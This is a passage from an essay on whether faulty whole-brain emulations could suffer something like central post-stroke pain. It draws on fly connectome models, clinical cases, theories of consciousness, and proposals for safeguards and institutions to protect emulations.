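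**Wrong sign or strength of inhibition.** The APL cells show that this error happens in practice, and it is probably the closest match to a known pain mechanism, the buildup of chloride inside neurons. In both cases, a signal that should quiet a neuron excites it instead. But the two faults affect different connections. Mineault describes the wiring as a matrix in which $A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$. Predicting the wrong transmitter for a neuron reverses the sign of every entry in its column, which contains its effects on other neurons. Chloride buildup in a neuron changes only the inhibitory entries in its row, which contains the signals it receives. A model would need a separate chloride level for each neuron to reproduce this accurately, and the fly models don't have one.

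The strength of inhibition could also be wrong because Schons expects the first emulations to combine measurements from many people. One person's spinal neurons might balance moderate excitation with moderate inhibition, and another's strong excitation with strong inhibition. A model that combined the second person's excitation with the first person's inhibition could let signals from an ordinary touch into the pain pathway, even if every measurement was correct.

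**Wrong ion channel settings.** The neurons in both fly models have no ion channels, so they can't produce the calcium-driven bursts that surgeons record in the human thalamus. More detailed models can, which makes them more realistic but also gives them more ways to fail. A wrong setting for the T-type channels could make relay cells burst too easily, and too much Nav1.3 could make them respond too strongly. These errors would closely resemble the changes in patients' cells, but it is doubtful that the resemblance extends to pain, because bursting also occurs in people without pain, and mice without Nav1.3 can still become hypersensitive.

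**The global gain could be too high.** If the constant in the fly model were 30% larger, about 125 synapses acting together could make a resting neuron fire, instead of about 160. Shiu and colleagues found that their results held after a change of this size. A larger error would amplify all signals, including those for vision and movement as well as pain, and would strengthen inhibition. Central sensitization is much more selective, so an emulation with this fault would probably look more like someone having a seizure than someone with central pain.

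A single constant can still be wrong in one place and roughly right in others. In a real fly, a smell activates 5–10% of the Kenyon cells. In the model, every smell activated about 70% of them, mostly because neurons at an earlier stage of the smell pathway excited one another too strongly. A weak input was enough to start this loop, and 67% of the Kenyon cells kept firing after the input stopped. Reducing one class of synapse to 15% of its assigned strength brought the number of active cells near normal, but giving the APL cells their correct sign did not. The loop generated activity from its own connections alone, which is roughly what some researchers think the thalamus or dorsal horn does in central pain.

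**Plasticity acting on abnormal input.** Minnick and colleagues also tested what happens when such a circuit can learn. Flies learn to avoid a smell because a punishment signal weakens the output synapses of the Kenyon cells active at the time. In the model, the researchers gave the punishment signal without any smell. The Kenyon cells were firing anyway, so their synapses weakened, and afterwards none of the 20 simulated flies reached the source of the smell. After the researchers turned down the overactive loop, the same signal had almost no effect, and all 20 flies reached the source.

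The learning rule worked as intended in both versions, but in the faulty one it turned meaningless activity into a lasting aversion. Something similar might happen if plasticity in a human emulation strengthened the wrong synapses in response to abnormal thalamic activity. It is hard to say how closely this would resemble a patient's brain, because nobody knows which changes after a stroke lead to pain and which are harmless. Some of these changes may also depend on glia.

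### A human emulation with no spinothalamic input

Leaving out an input pathway is an easy mistake to make. The neurons that give rise to the spinothalamic tract are in the spinal cord, so a team that scanned only the brain would find the ends of their fibres but not the cells. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the brain's neurons, and an emulation with no spinothalamic input could meet that standard. A team that also scanned the cord could still lose track of the fibres. With slices 20 nanometres apart, a fibre half a metre long crosses 25 million images, and a mistake in any of them can break the trace.

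Suppose a team has copied a healthy person's brain accurately in every other respect. Switching the emulation on would affect the model thalamus like cutting both spinothalamic tracts at the top of the neck. Pain and temperature signals from the face could still reach it, because they enter through the brainstem. Touch signals from the rest of the body take a separate pathway to the thalamus, and they could also reach it if the team fed simulated signals into the brainstem where the spinal part of that pathway ends.

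In an emulation with plasticity off and no signals from a body, any effects would appear almost immediately and then change little. Relay cells in the ventral posterior thalamus would lose some of their steady excitation. They would fall silent in a simple model, but some might start to burst in a model with T-type channels. The thalamic reticular nucleus might also become less active, which would weaken inhibition elsewhere in the thalamus. This resembles the first hours after a stroke. A few patients have pain from the start, so an emulation without plasticity could in principle have the same fault, but it could not undergo the changes that seem to come before pain in most patients.

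On Craig's theory, a complete gap might be safer than a partial one. If the whole tract is missing, the signals that can cause pain are gone along with the cold signals that normally restrain them. If the team had traced half the fibres, it might have lost more of the cold signals than of the signals that can cause pain. This fits the view of several researchers that central pain after a brainstem stroke or spinal injury depends on the fibres that survive. The idea is speculative, but it means that repairing part of a pathway would not necessarily reduce the risk.

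If the emulation had a simulated body but plasticity stayed off, touch signals could reach the thalamus. Pinprick and cold signals from the hand would still be lost, because the tract that normally carries them is missing. If some thalamic neurons had lost inhibition, they might respond too strongly to touch, much as in allodynia. However, misreading touch as pain usually seems to require neurons to become more sensitive over time, which they couldn't do without plasticity.

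If an emulation ran with plasticity on and no body, its neurons might raise their gain to make up for the lost input until noise produced most of their activity. The closest human case would be the pain that some people have after losing all connection between the brain and the lower spinal cord. But the emulation would also lack sight, hearing and touch, which is a more extreme loss than almost any patient has had, so anything that went wrong might have little to do with the spinothalamic tract.

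An emulation with both plasticity and a simulated body would most closely match a patient some months after a stroke, because it would have damaged input, surviving touch signals and time to reorganize. The nerve block trial suggests that pain in a patient's limb often depends on signals from that limb. The team could test for this much more cleanly than doctors can, by setting the signals from one arm to zero without numbing anything or putting a drug in the blood.

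The outcome would depend heavily on the plasticity rules. The simplest rule, which strengthens synapses between neurons that fire together, leads to runaway growth unless modellers add something to stabilize it. An emulation with a bad rule might have constant seizures or fall silent long before it developed anything like central pain. An emulation with perfect rules might not develop central pain either, since most people who lose part of this pathway don't.

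An emulation's speed also affects whether tests would reveal such a fault, because central pain usually starts late. At the speed of the Fudan model, three months of brain time would take about 30 years, so no test would last long enough to show a delayed fault. An emulation that ran 100 times faster than a brain would reach three months of brain time in less than a day, possibly before anyone had looked at the results.

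### Why normal behaviour would not rule out a fault

Judging such an emulation by whether it moves, talks and solves problems like a healthy person can be misleading. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) show this in *The digital sphinx*, where they used the wiring map of a nematode worm, which has 302 neurons and no legs, to control a simulated fly.

The fly's body had 148 sensors for the positions and movements of its parts. The researchers mixed these signals at random and fed them into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, without trying to match any sensor to a suitable neuron. They then trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the 42 motors in the fly's legs. They rewarded the network for copying the movements of real flies and left the worm's connections unchanged.

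The fly walked very realistically, with natural joint angles and leg coordination, but the model contained nothing about how a fly's brain controls walking. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's brain, because all the learning took place in the trained network. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the study appeared two weeks after a company called Eon Systems said it had "uploaded" a fly brain and released a video of it controlling a virtual body.

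In the public reviews that the journal eLife published with *The digital sphinx*, one reviewer noted that Brunton and colleagues never tried the random network, which leaves that part of their explanation untested. Others pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, which may have made walking an easy case, and that the same method might fail at tasks such as navigating by sight. These objections to the explanation are reasonable, but they don't weaken the main result, that lifelike movement can come from a brain model that is completely wrong for the body.

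The trained network that turns an emulated brain's commands into movement is the worrying part, because it could hide pain caused by a fault in the emulation. Suppose a team trained the network to make a virtual body move like a healthy person's. If the emulated brain tried to hold its left arm still because the arm hurt, the network might learn to turn those commands into a normal arm swing. The training would then hide one of the few outward signs of pain without changing anything in the brain that caused the pain.

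Avoiding trained networks would not solve the problem. Minnick and colleagues used fixed rules to connect their fly model to its body, and the simulated flies reached 95% of the smell sources in a set of obstacle courses. They did so even though far too many of their Kenyon cells were firing and their APL cells were exciting neurons they should have inhibited, because finding smells didn't depend on the faulty parts. The fault affected behaviour only when the researchers tested learning without a smell.

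Comparing an emulation with brain recordings helps only if the recordings cover the right neurons in enough detail. The Fudan model's activity correlated at 0.75 with real scans across the cortex, although its wiring was largely guesswork. ZAPBench, a test for models of larval zebrafish, is much more detailed, but it scores a model by its average error over more than 70,000 neurons. If 70 of those neurons had errors 50 times larger than the rest, the average would rise by only about 5%, so a fault confined to a small relay nucleus could easily have little effect on the score.

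An ordinary neurological examination would reveal missing spinothalamic input within minutes, because the emulation would fail to notice a pinprick or a hot surface on its simulated hand. The team might then conclude that the emulation couldn't feel pain in that hand. That wouldn't follow, because in patients with central pain, a hand that can't feel a pinprick often hurts.

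## The inference from patients to emulations, and what it means for safeguards

Central pain in patients tells us something about emulations only if an argument with four premises works:

1. Central pain is real suffering.
2. Faults in the nervous system can cause it without any injury to the part of the body that hurts.
3. An emulation that reproduces the relevant causal dynamics of a brain also reproduces the brain's experiences.
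4. Some emulation errors reproduce the dynamics that cause central pain.

If all four are true, a faulty emulation could suffer although nothing painful was happening to it.

Patients' reports and choices strongly support premise 1. Premise 2 is about as secure, because it holds whether the damaged brain generates the pain itself or misreads ordinary signals from the body. If misreading is the only mechanism, though, a faulty emulation would need some simulated signals before it could suffer. Premises 3 and 4 are much less certain. No clinical study can support premise 3, since every patient has a living brain.

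### Whether a copy of a brain in pain is in pain

Premise 3 is easiest to defend if one accepts computational functionalism, the view that having a mind consists in carrying out the right computations. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that this view rests on several claims that a critic can reject separately. One is the physical Church–Turing thesis, which implies that a Turing machine, an idealized computer, can do anything a brain does. But someone could accept that a computer can reproduce every signal in Frau R's brain and still deny that the computer would feel anything.

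Biological naturalists do deny it. According to *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026), they think consciousness occurs only in the right kind of biological system, and suggest that it may depend on features such as metabolism, cell membranes or the way an organism maintains itself. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) summarizes objections from Eric Mandelbaum, who raises the possibility that consciousness arises from the exchange of information between electrical and chemical forms. If so, an emulation might have to copy the brain in much finer detail than supporters of emulation expect.

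*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) replies that critics have to explain what biological material does for consciousness. If another medium can do the same job, the material doesn't matter. The demand is fair, but functionalists face a similar one because they can't yet specify which computations are sufficient for pain.

The biological objection may be an objection to premise 4. If the "relevant" dynamics include metabolism, an emulation that reproduced them might well have the experience. But an emulation without metabolism could not reproduce those dynamics, whatever errors it contained.

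Integrated information theory (IIT) leads to a different objection. It measures consciousness by how the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole, so a computer's consciousness depends on its hardware rather than the program it runs. In *Consciousness* (2014), Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch conclude that digital computers running faithful simulations of the human brain "would experience next to nothing". *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explains that this would be true even of a flawless simulation. Under IIT, two machines that do exactly the same job can differ in consciousness, and *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that even inactive elements affect consciousness according to the theory.

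IIT doesn't require living tissue, however. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that a conventional computer would probably divide into many parts without any meaningful causal structure, but that a silicon brain built very much like a natural one would be conscious as we are. A faulty emulation might therefore suffer on chips whose physical connections copied the brain's, but not on an ordinary server. Running emulations on ordinary servers would be an excellent safeguard if IIT were true, but it wouldn't help if computational functionalism were true.

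Functionalists often reply with a thought experiment about replacing neurons, and Reducing Suffering's *which computations do i care about* includes a version of it. Suppose surgeons replaced all of a sleeping woman's neurons with artificial ones that sent the same signals. If she had thalamic pain, she would wake up and complain about the same burning arm. It is hard to believe that her pain could have vanished without her noticing.

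But this woman would still have a physical network connected like a brain, and supporters of IIT could also accept that network as conscious. The thought experiment doesn't show that a program would be in pain if it only calculated what those artificial neurons would do. Premise 3 is therefore plausible but unproven. Anyone who rejects it can accept all the clinical evidence and still deny that an emulation could suffer.

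### Whether an emulation error would act like a stroke

Most patients with central pain have damage in one place and a brain that otherwise works. An early, crude human emulation might have errors everywhere, and so lack whatever the working parts of a patient's brain contribute to suffering. This is a good reason to doubt that it would have anything like central pain.

It is less reassuring about later versions. A team would presumably keep correcting errors until the emulation could think and talk, and by then it would have a mostly working brain with a few remaining faults, much like a patient. Suffering may also require less of the brain than one might expect, since Feinstein's patient Roger still suffered after losing nearly all of his insula and anterior cingulate cortex.

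Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation called Emma, which a company builds by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first Emma's processing is incoherent. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, it resembles that of someone who is dreaming or psychotic. Bradley and Saad think Emma would plausibly have sensations and emotions by then, although she still couldn't do useful work. If so, an emulation could be in pain long before it could tell anyone. The story is invented, so it isn't evidence that an emulation would develop this way.

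Another objection is that most strokes cause no pain, even when they damage the sensory thalamus. If patients are a good guide, an error that resembled a stroke would probably be painless. That is compatible with premise 4, which requires only that some errors cause pain.

However, the rate in patients can't be used as the probability that a faulty emulation suffers, because emulation errors have different causes. One wrong setting could affect every cell of a certain type throughout the brain, which no stroke does. Nobody knows how many such errors an emulation would contain or how many of them would cause pain. The argument therefore shows at most that a faulty emulation could suffer.

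Copying would make the number of emulations a poor guide to the risk. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each independently built emulation has a 2% chance of a painful fault. The chance that at least one of 50 has such a fault is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

If a company instead makes 50 copies of one emulation and runs them in similar conditions, the chance stays at about 2%, but if the emulation has the fault, all 50 copies will probably suffer.

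Doctors also learn about central pain only from people who survive and can describe it, so the evidence excludes faults that quickly kill people or leave them unable to communicate. Critics can fairly say that the evidence covers a narrow range of faults and that an emulation's faults might fall outside that range.

But the missing cases could include severe pain as well as no pain. An emulation doesn't need to breathe, so it could keep running with a fault that would kill a person. Bradley and Saad add that emulations might undergo "alien harms", which humans can't undergo or even imagine. That possibility is hard to dismiss, but central pain provides no evidence for it.

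### Sandberg's precautions

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. BioEdge describes the rule as assuming that an emulation could have the original brain's mental properties and treating it accordingly. Sandberg told Live Science (*Uploading the Mind*) that people probably won't agree on whether software can suffer and will have no easy way to prove it, so it is better to be cautious.

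Central pain shows that the original brain can be the wrong comparison for judging how an emulation feels. A faulty copy of a healthy brain could be in agony, and a patient with a similar fault would be a better guide to what it feels. Sandberg partly allows for this by warning that flawed scans could produce brain-damaged emulations, which we would have a duty to look after.

For emulated animals, Sandberg suggests virtual painkillers or leaving out the pain systems. A virtual painkiller could be a simulation of what a drug does to its receptors. It would probably then work no better against central pain than the drug does in patients, which is often not very well. Tamasauskas, Silva-Passadouro and colleagues (2024), in *Management of Central Poststroke Pain*, reviewed 42 studies with 1,451 participants. They could combine 12 of the studies to compare treatments with control conditions:

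| Treatment | Average reduction in pain, in standard deviations | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 0.36 | 0.03 to 0.68 |
| Physical treatments | 0.55 | −0.18 to 1.28 |
| Electrical or magnetic stimulation | 0.64 | 0.19 to 1.08 |

If patients' ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points on a 10-point scale, the drugs reduced pain by about 0.7 points more than the control conditions did. An analysis of 14 other studies found much larger falls in pain, averaging 58% with drugs and 31% with stimulation. But it included only changes after treatment, so an unknown share of those falls may be due to placebo effects or natural improvement.

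An emulator could also simulate an electrode without operating on anyone. In motor cortex stimulation, surgeons place electrodes over the part of the brain that controls movement. *Motor cortex stimulation for central pain following a traumatic brain injury* (2006) describes a patient who still had pain relief after 12 months. *Neuromodulation approaches and applications in the management of post-stroke pain* (Cox, Wood and colleagues, 2026) lists four studies of the treatment for central post-stroke pain. All four reported less pain, but only one, with six patients, compared real stimulation with a sham. In another, patients with thalamic strokes improved more than those with strokes elsewhere.

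The results for electrodes deeper in the brain are no better. In the largest series of stroke patients that Cox and colleagues list, deep brain stimulation helped 36% of 39 people, again without a sham comparison. Such comparisons matter because in one trial of non-invasive magnetic stimulation, pain fell by about 17–20% in the short term under every condition, including the sham.

In a trial of deep brain stimulation, nine people had electrodes placed in and near the ventral striatum, a region involved in motivation. Switching the electrodes on made no significant difference to ratings of pain or to how much the pain disabled the patients, but it eased their depression and the emotional side of the pain. The trial was small, so the result needs repeating, but it suggests that a virtual treatment might relieve distress even if it didn't change the abnormal pain signals.

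### Why blocking or cutting the pathway may fail

Silencing an emulation's simulated nociceptors would stop a simulated burn from hurting, but a faulty thalamus could still generate pain or turn touch into pain. The nerve blocks that relieved stroke patients silenced touch fibres as well as nociceptors, so their success doesn't show that blocking nociceptors alone would be enough.

Wheeler, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Case Report*, describe a woman born without working Nav1.7, the sodium channel that nociceptors need to signal pain. She broke her pelvis, apparently while giving birth, and felt nothing. Doctors didn't find the fractures for two months. Bleeding had also pressed on a nerve root, and she later developed constant buzzing and electric shocks in her legs and a vice-like squeezing in her pelvis when she walked. She sought treatment at a pain clinic, but gabapentin didn't help,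 and her symptoms persisted six years after the birth.

The patient's pain came from a damaged nerve, not from the brain or spinal cord, and it is hard to know what "pain" means to someone who had never felt it. Still, the case suggests that neuropathic pain can occur without the channel that ordinary pain depends on.

Before her injury, she had apparently never developed neuropathic pain, even though she had lacked normal nociceptor signals since birth. So the absence of these signals probably isn't enough to cause it, at least in a brain that has developed without them. An emulation of an adult would lose them suddenly, which might have a different effect.

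Deleting the spinothalamic tract seems riskier, because surgeons have cut it in many patients and the results are often bad. The first of these operations, called cordotomies, greatly relieved the pain in both of the patient's legs within two weeks in 1911. But *History of Spinal Cord "Pain" Pathways Including the Pathways Not Taken* (Basbaum, 2022) reports that the pain almost always returns. In one series of patients without cancer, relief had fallen to 20% within a year, although autopsies confirmed that the surgery had succeeded. Cordotomy can also cause central pain. *The human spinothalamic tract* (Allam, Larkin and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that 33% to 73% of patients can develop pain on the opposite side of the body after a one-sided cordotomy.

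One reason is that pain signals have other routes to the brain. Basbaum cut the left half of the spinal cord in rats and, several segments away, the right half. No long fibre could easily have passed both cuts, but the rats still moved their heads to stop a painful stimulus to a hind paw. Basbaum thinks chains of short neurons carried the signals around the cuts. Allam and colleagues add that a cordotomy may free neighbouring neurons from inhibition, so that they pass on more pain signals.

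An emulation could have the same problems. If its builders copied the short chains correctly, deleting the long tract would leave those chains working. The neurons that lost their input would be as vulnerable as in an emulation built without the tract. Turning plasticity off might prevent late-onset pain, but the emulation then couldn't form lasting memories, so its builders would probably want to turn plasticity on eventually.

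### Deletions that might be safer

Cutting a pathway leaves behind the neurons that used to receive its signals. A safer change would either preserve their ordinary input or remove the neurons whose activity causes the suffering. These options differ in what they could achieve:

| Change to the emulation | Closest human case | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hold nociceptor signals at their resting level, but leave touch and temperature alone | Being born without working Nav1.7 | A central fault could still generate pain or misread touch |
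| Delete the spinothalamic tract | Cordotomy | Neurons further along lose their input |
| Delete the ventral posterior thalamus | Thalamic stroke | The cortex loses input, and other parts of the thalamus may lose inhibition |
| Delete only the overactive cells that drive the pain | Surgery on the dorsal root entry zone | The team may pick the wrong cells or remove healthy ones too |
| Delete everything that can produce suffering | None | Nobody knows what this includes |

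Holding nociceptor signals at their resting level looks like the best way to prevent accidental pain from a simulated body. It avoids a sudden loss of input, but it doesn't repair a central fault. Deleting the overactive cells could stop central pain if the team could find them. Deleting everything that produces suffering would work by definition, but it might remove so much that the result no longer emulated the original person.

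In a few patients, further brain damage has ended central pain. *Disappearance of central thalamic pain syndrome after contralateral parietal lobe lesion*, by Helmchen, Lindig and colleagues, describes a patient whose thalamic pain had resisted every treatment but disappeared after new damage to the parietal lobe on the other side of the brain. Helmchen and colleagues suggest the pain depended on an imbalance between circuits in the two hemispheres. Other doctors have described thalamic pain that ended after a stroke beneath the parietal cortex, and a man whose severe back pain disappeared after a thalamic stroke.

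These cases show that an extra deletion might help, but not where to make it. Doctors are also much more likely to publish a surprising cure than a second stroke that changed nothing, so nobody knows how often a second stroke ends the pain.

Removing the ability to feel pain could itself be harmful. Bradley and Saad consider giving Emma a disabled "pain center" from the start and argue that this would probably impair her ability to function. The woman without Nav1.7 had burns, fractures and injuries to her eyes and tongue as a child, and people with pain asymbolia may ignore serious danger. There is probably no single pain centre to disable, so an attempt to remove pain could easily damage other abilities.

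This is a good objection to disabling pain in every emulation as a precaution. It is weaker if the emulation has no body, or a simulated one that can't be injured, because pain then has less to protect. It is also a poor reason to refuse treatment to an emulation in constant agony. An emulation that understood the choice might reasonably give up some abilities for relief, as most of Falci's spinal patients did.

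### What an emulator could do that a doctor cannot

The people running an emulation could pause it, restore the missing connections and restart it, whereas a doctor can't replace a dead thalamus. Pausing should stop the pain at once, assuming experience requires the emulation to be running.

Correcting the original error might not be enough if plasticity had already changed other circuits. The team could then restore a backup from before the pain began and correct the error there. The emulation would lose everything it had learned since the backup, which Sandberg compares to a partial death. It would also lose its memory of the pain, though the suffering would still have happened.

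Researchers could test treatments on an emulation in ways that would be unacceptable with a patient. They could delete a small region, observe the effect, restore the region and try another. They could also imitate the second strokes that ended some patients' pain and find out whether the location mattered. But if the emulation suffers, each test may cause another episode of pain, and running a thousand copies in parallel could create a thousand sufferers. It would make sense to do as much of this work as possible on small pieces of the circuit before running the whole brain.

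Some researchers might deliberately cause central pain in emulations because it is hard to study in people. Bradley and Saad mention a 2024 study that simulated the brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease and remarked that virtual interventions, unlike experiments on people, have no limits. Such interventions are harmless if the model feels nothing, but if premise 3 is true and the model is a good enough emulation, causing central pain in it would be like causing it in a patient.

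Bradley and Saad also discuss monitoring an emulation and preventing any state that corresponds to pain in humans. In principle, an emulator could read every voltage and synaptic strength, far more than any brain scan can measure. But it is hard to know which of these numbers indicate suffering. Thalamic cells burst in people without pain, and some people in pain lack the usual pattern of brain activity. Bradley and Saad add that an emulation might spend much of its development in states outside the normal human range, where a marker based on human brains might not work.

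Cox and colleagues describe one patient whose slow and fast thalamic rhythms varied with pain over several days. A team could look for a similar signal in an emulation that can talk by asking it to rate its pain at many different times and finding the variables that best predict the ratings. The team could then monitor those variables in copies that can't report pain. This might be a useful warning system, but the variables might reflect the process of reporting rather than the suffering itself, and they might not indicate pain in a copy with a different fault.

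If IIT is true, the team would be reading the wrong thing, because the variables describe the simulated brain, while IIT implies that consciousness depends on the physical computer. A biological naturalist would also say that the team can't establish pain from the variables. So even reading every variable can't settle whether an emulation suffers until people agree on what makes any system suffer.

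Sandberg suggests asking a human emulation whether it feels conscious and whether it is in pain. This is probably the best available test, as it is for patients. The test would fail if the fault prevented the emulation from understanding the question, or if its developers had trained it to say that it was fine. Bradley and Saad point out that a company has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering rather than suffering itself. Such a company might adjust an emulation until a pain marker disappeared, without removing the pain.

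### Who would protect a faulty emulation

Chomanski argues that protecting emulations depends mainly on designing good institutions. People are especially vulnerable when they lack something they need and can get it only from someone who is free to withhold it. An emulation with central pain would be vulnerable in this way, because only the people running it could relieve the pain.

Chomanski examines whether creating such a being is acceptable by imagining a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child, on the condition that a man called Balthasar gets a device that can alter the child's moods or kill the child at any time. Accepting the offer would be fine if everyone always acted justly, and clearly wrong if people enjoyed cruelty. Chomanski thinks that in the real world, the answer depends on whether institutions can stop people from abusing this power.

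The obvious safeguards are licences for people who create emulations, inspections, penalties for abuse, and review boards like those that oversee research on humans. Chomanski doubts these would work well, because regulators can also be selfish or ignorant, and there is little solid evidence that review boards protect the people in studies. Chomanski prefers competition. Emulations could earn money and pay agencies to protect them, switching agencies if one served them badly. They might also choose which country to belong to, so that governments would compete for their taxes.

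Chomanski's proposal would work best for emulations that can hold a job and complain. An emulation in severe pain might be unable to work, and one with a damaged language system couldn't hire anyone. Chomanski also assumes that we can prevent gratuitous suffering in emulations and that their suffering will be knowable to us, but with central pain, detecting the suffering is much of the problem.

Chomanski's proposal for animal emulations would suit these cases better. Outsiders could sue on an emulation's behalf and keep part of any damages, which would give them a reason to look for abuse. This might also make them want abuse to happen, so Chomanski suggests that liability insurers could help control the risk. An insurer could require a developer to keep backups from before each change, limit the length of early runs, and let an outside team examine the emulation and question it in private.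 The insurer could set these conditions without first proving that the emulation can suffer. A court would have a much harder task, because it would have to decide without an agreed marker whether a silent emulation with abnormal thalamic activity was in pain.
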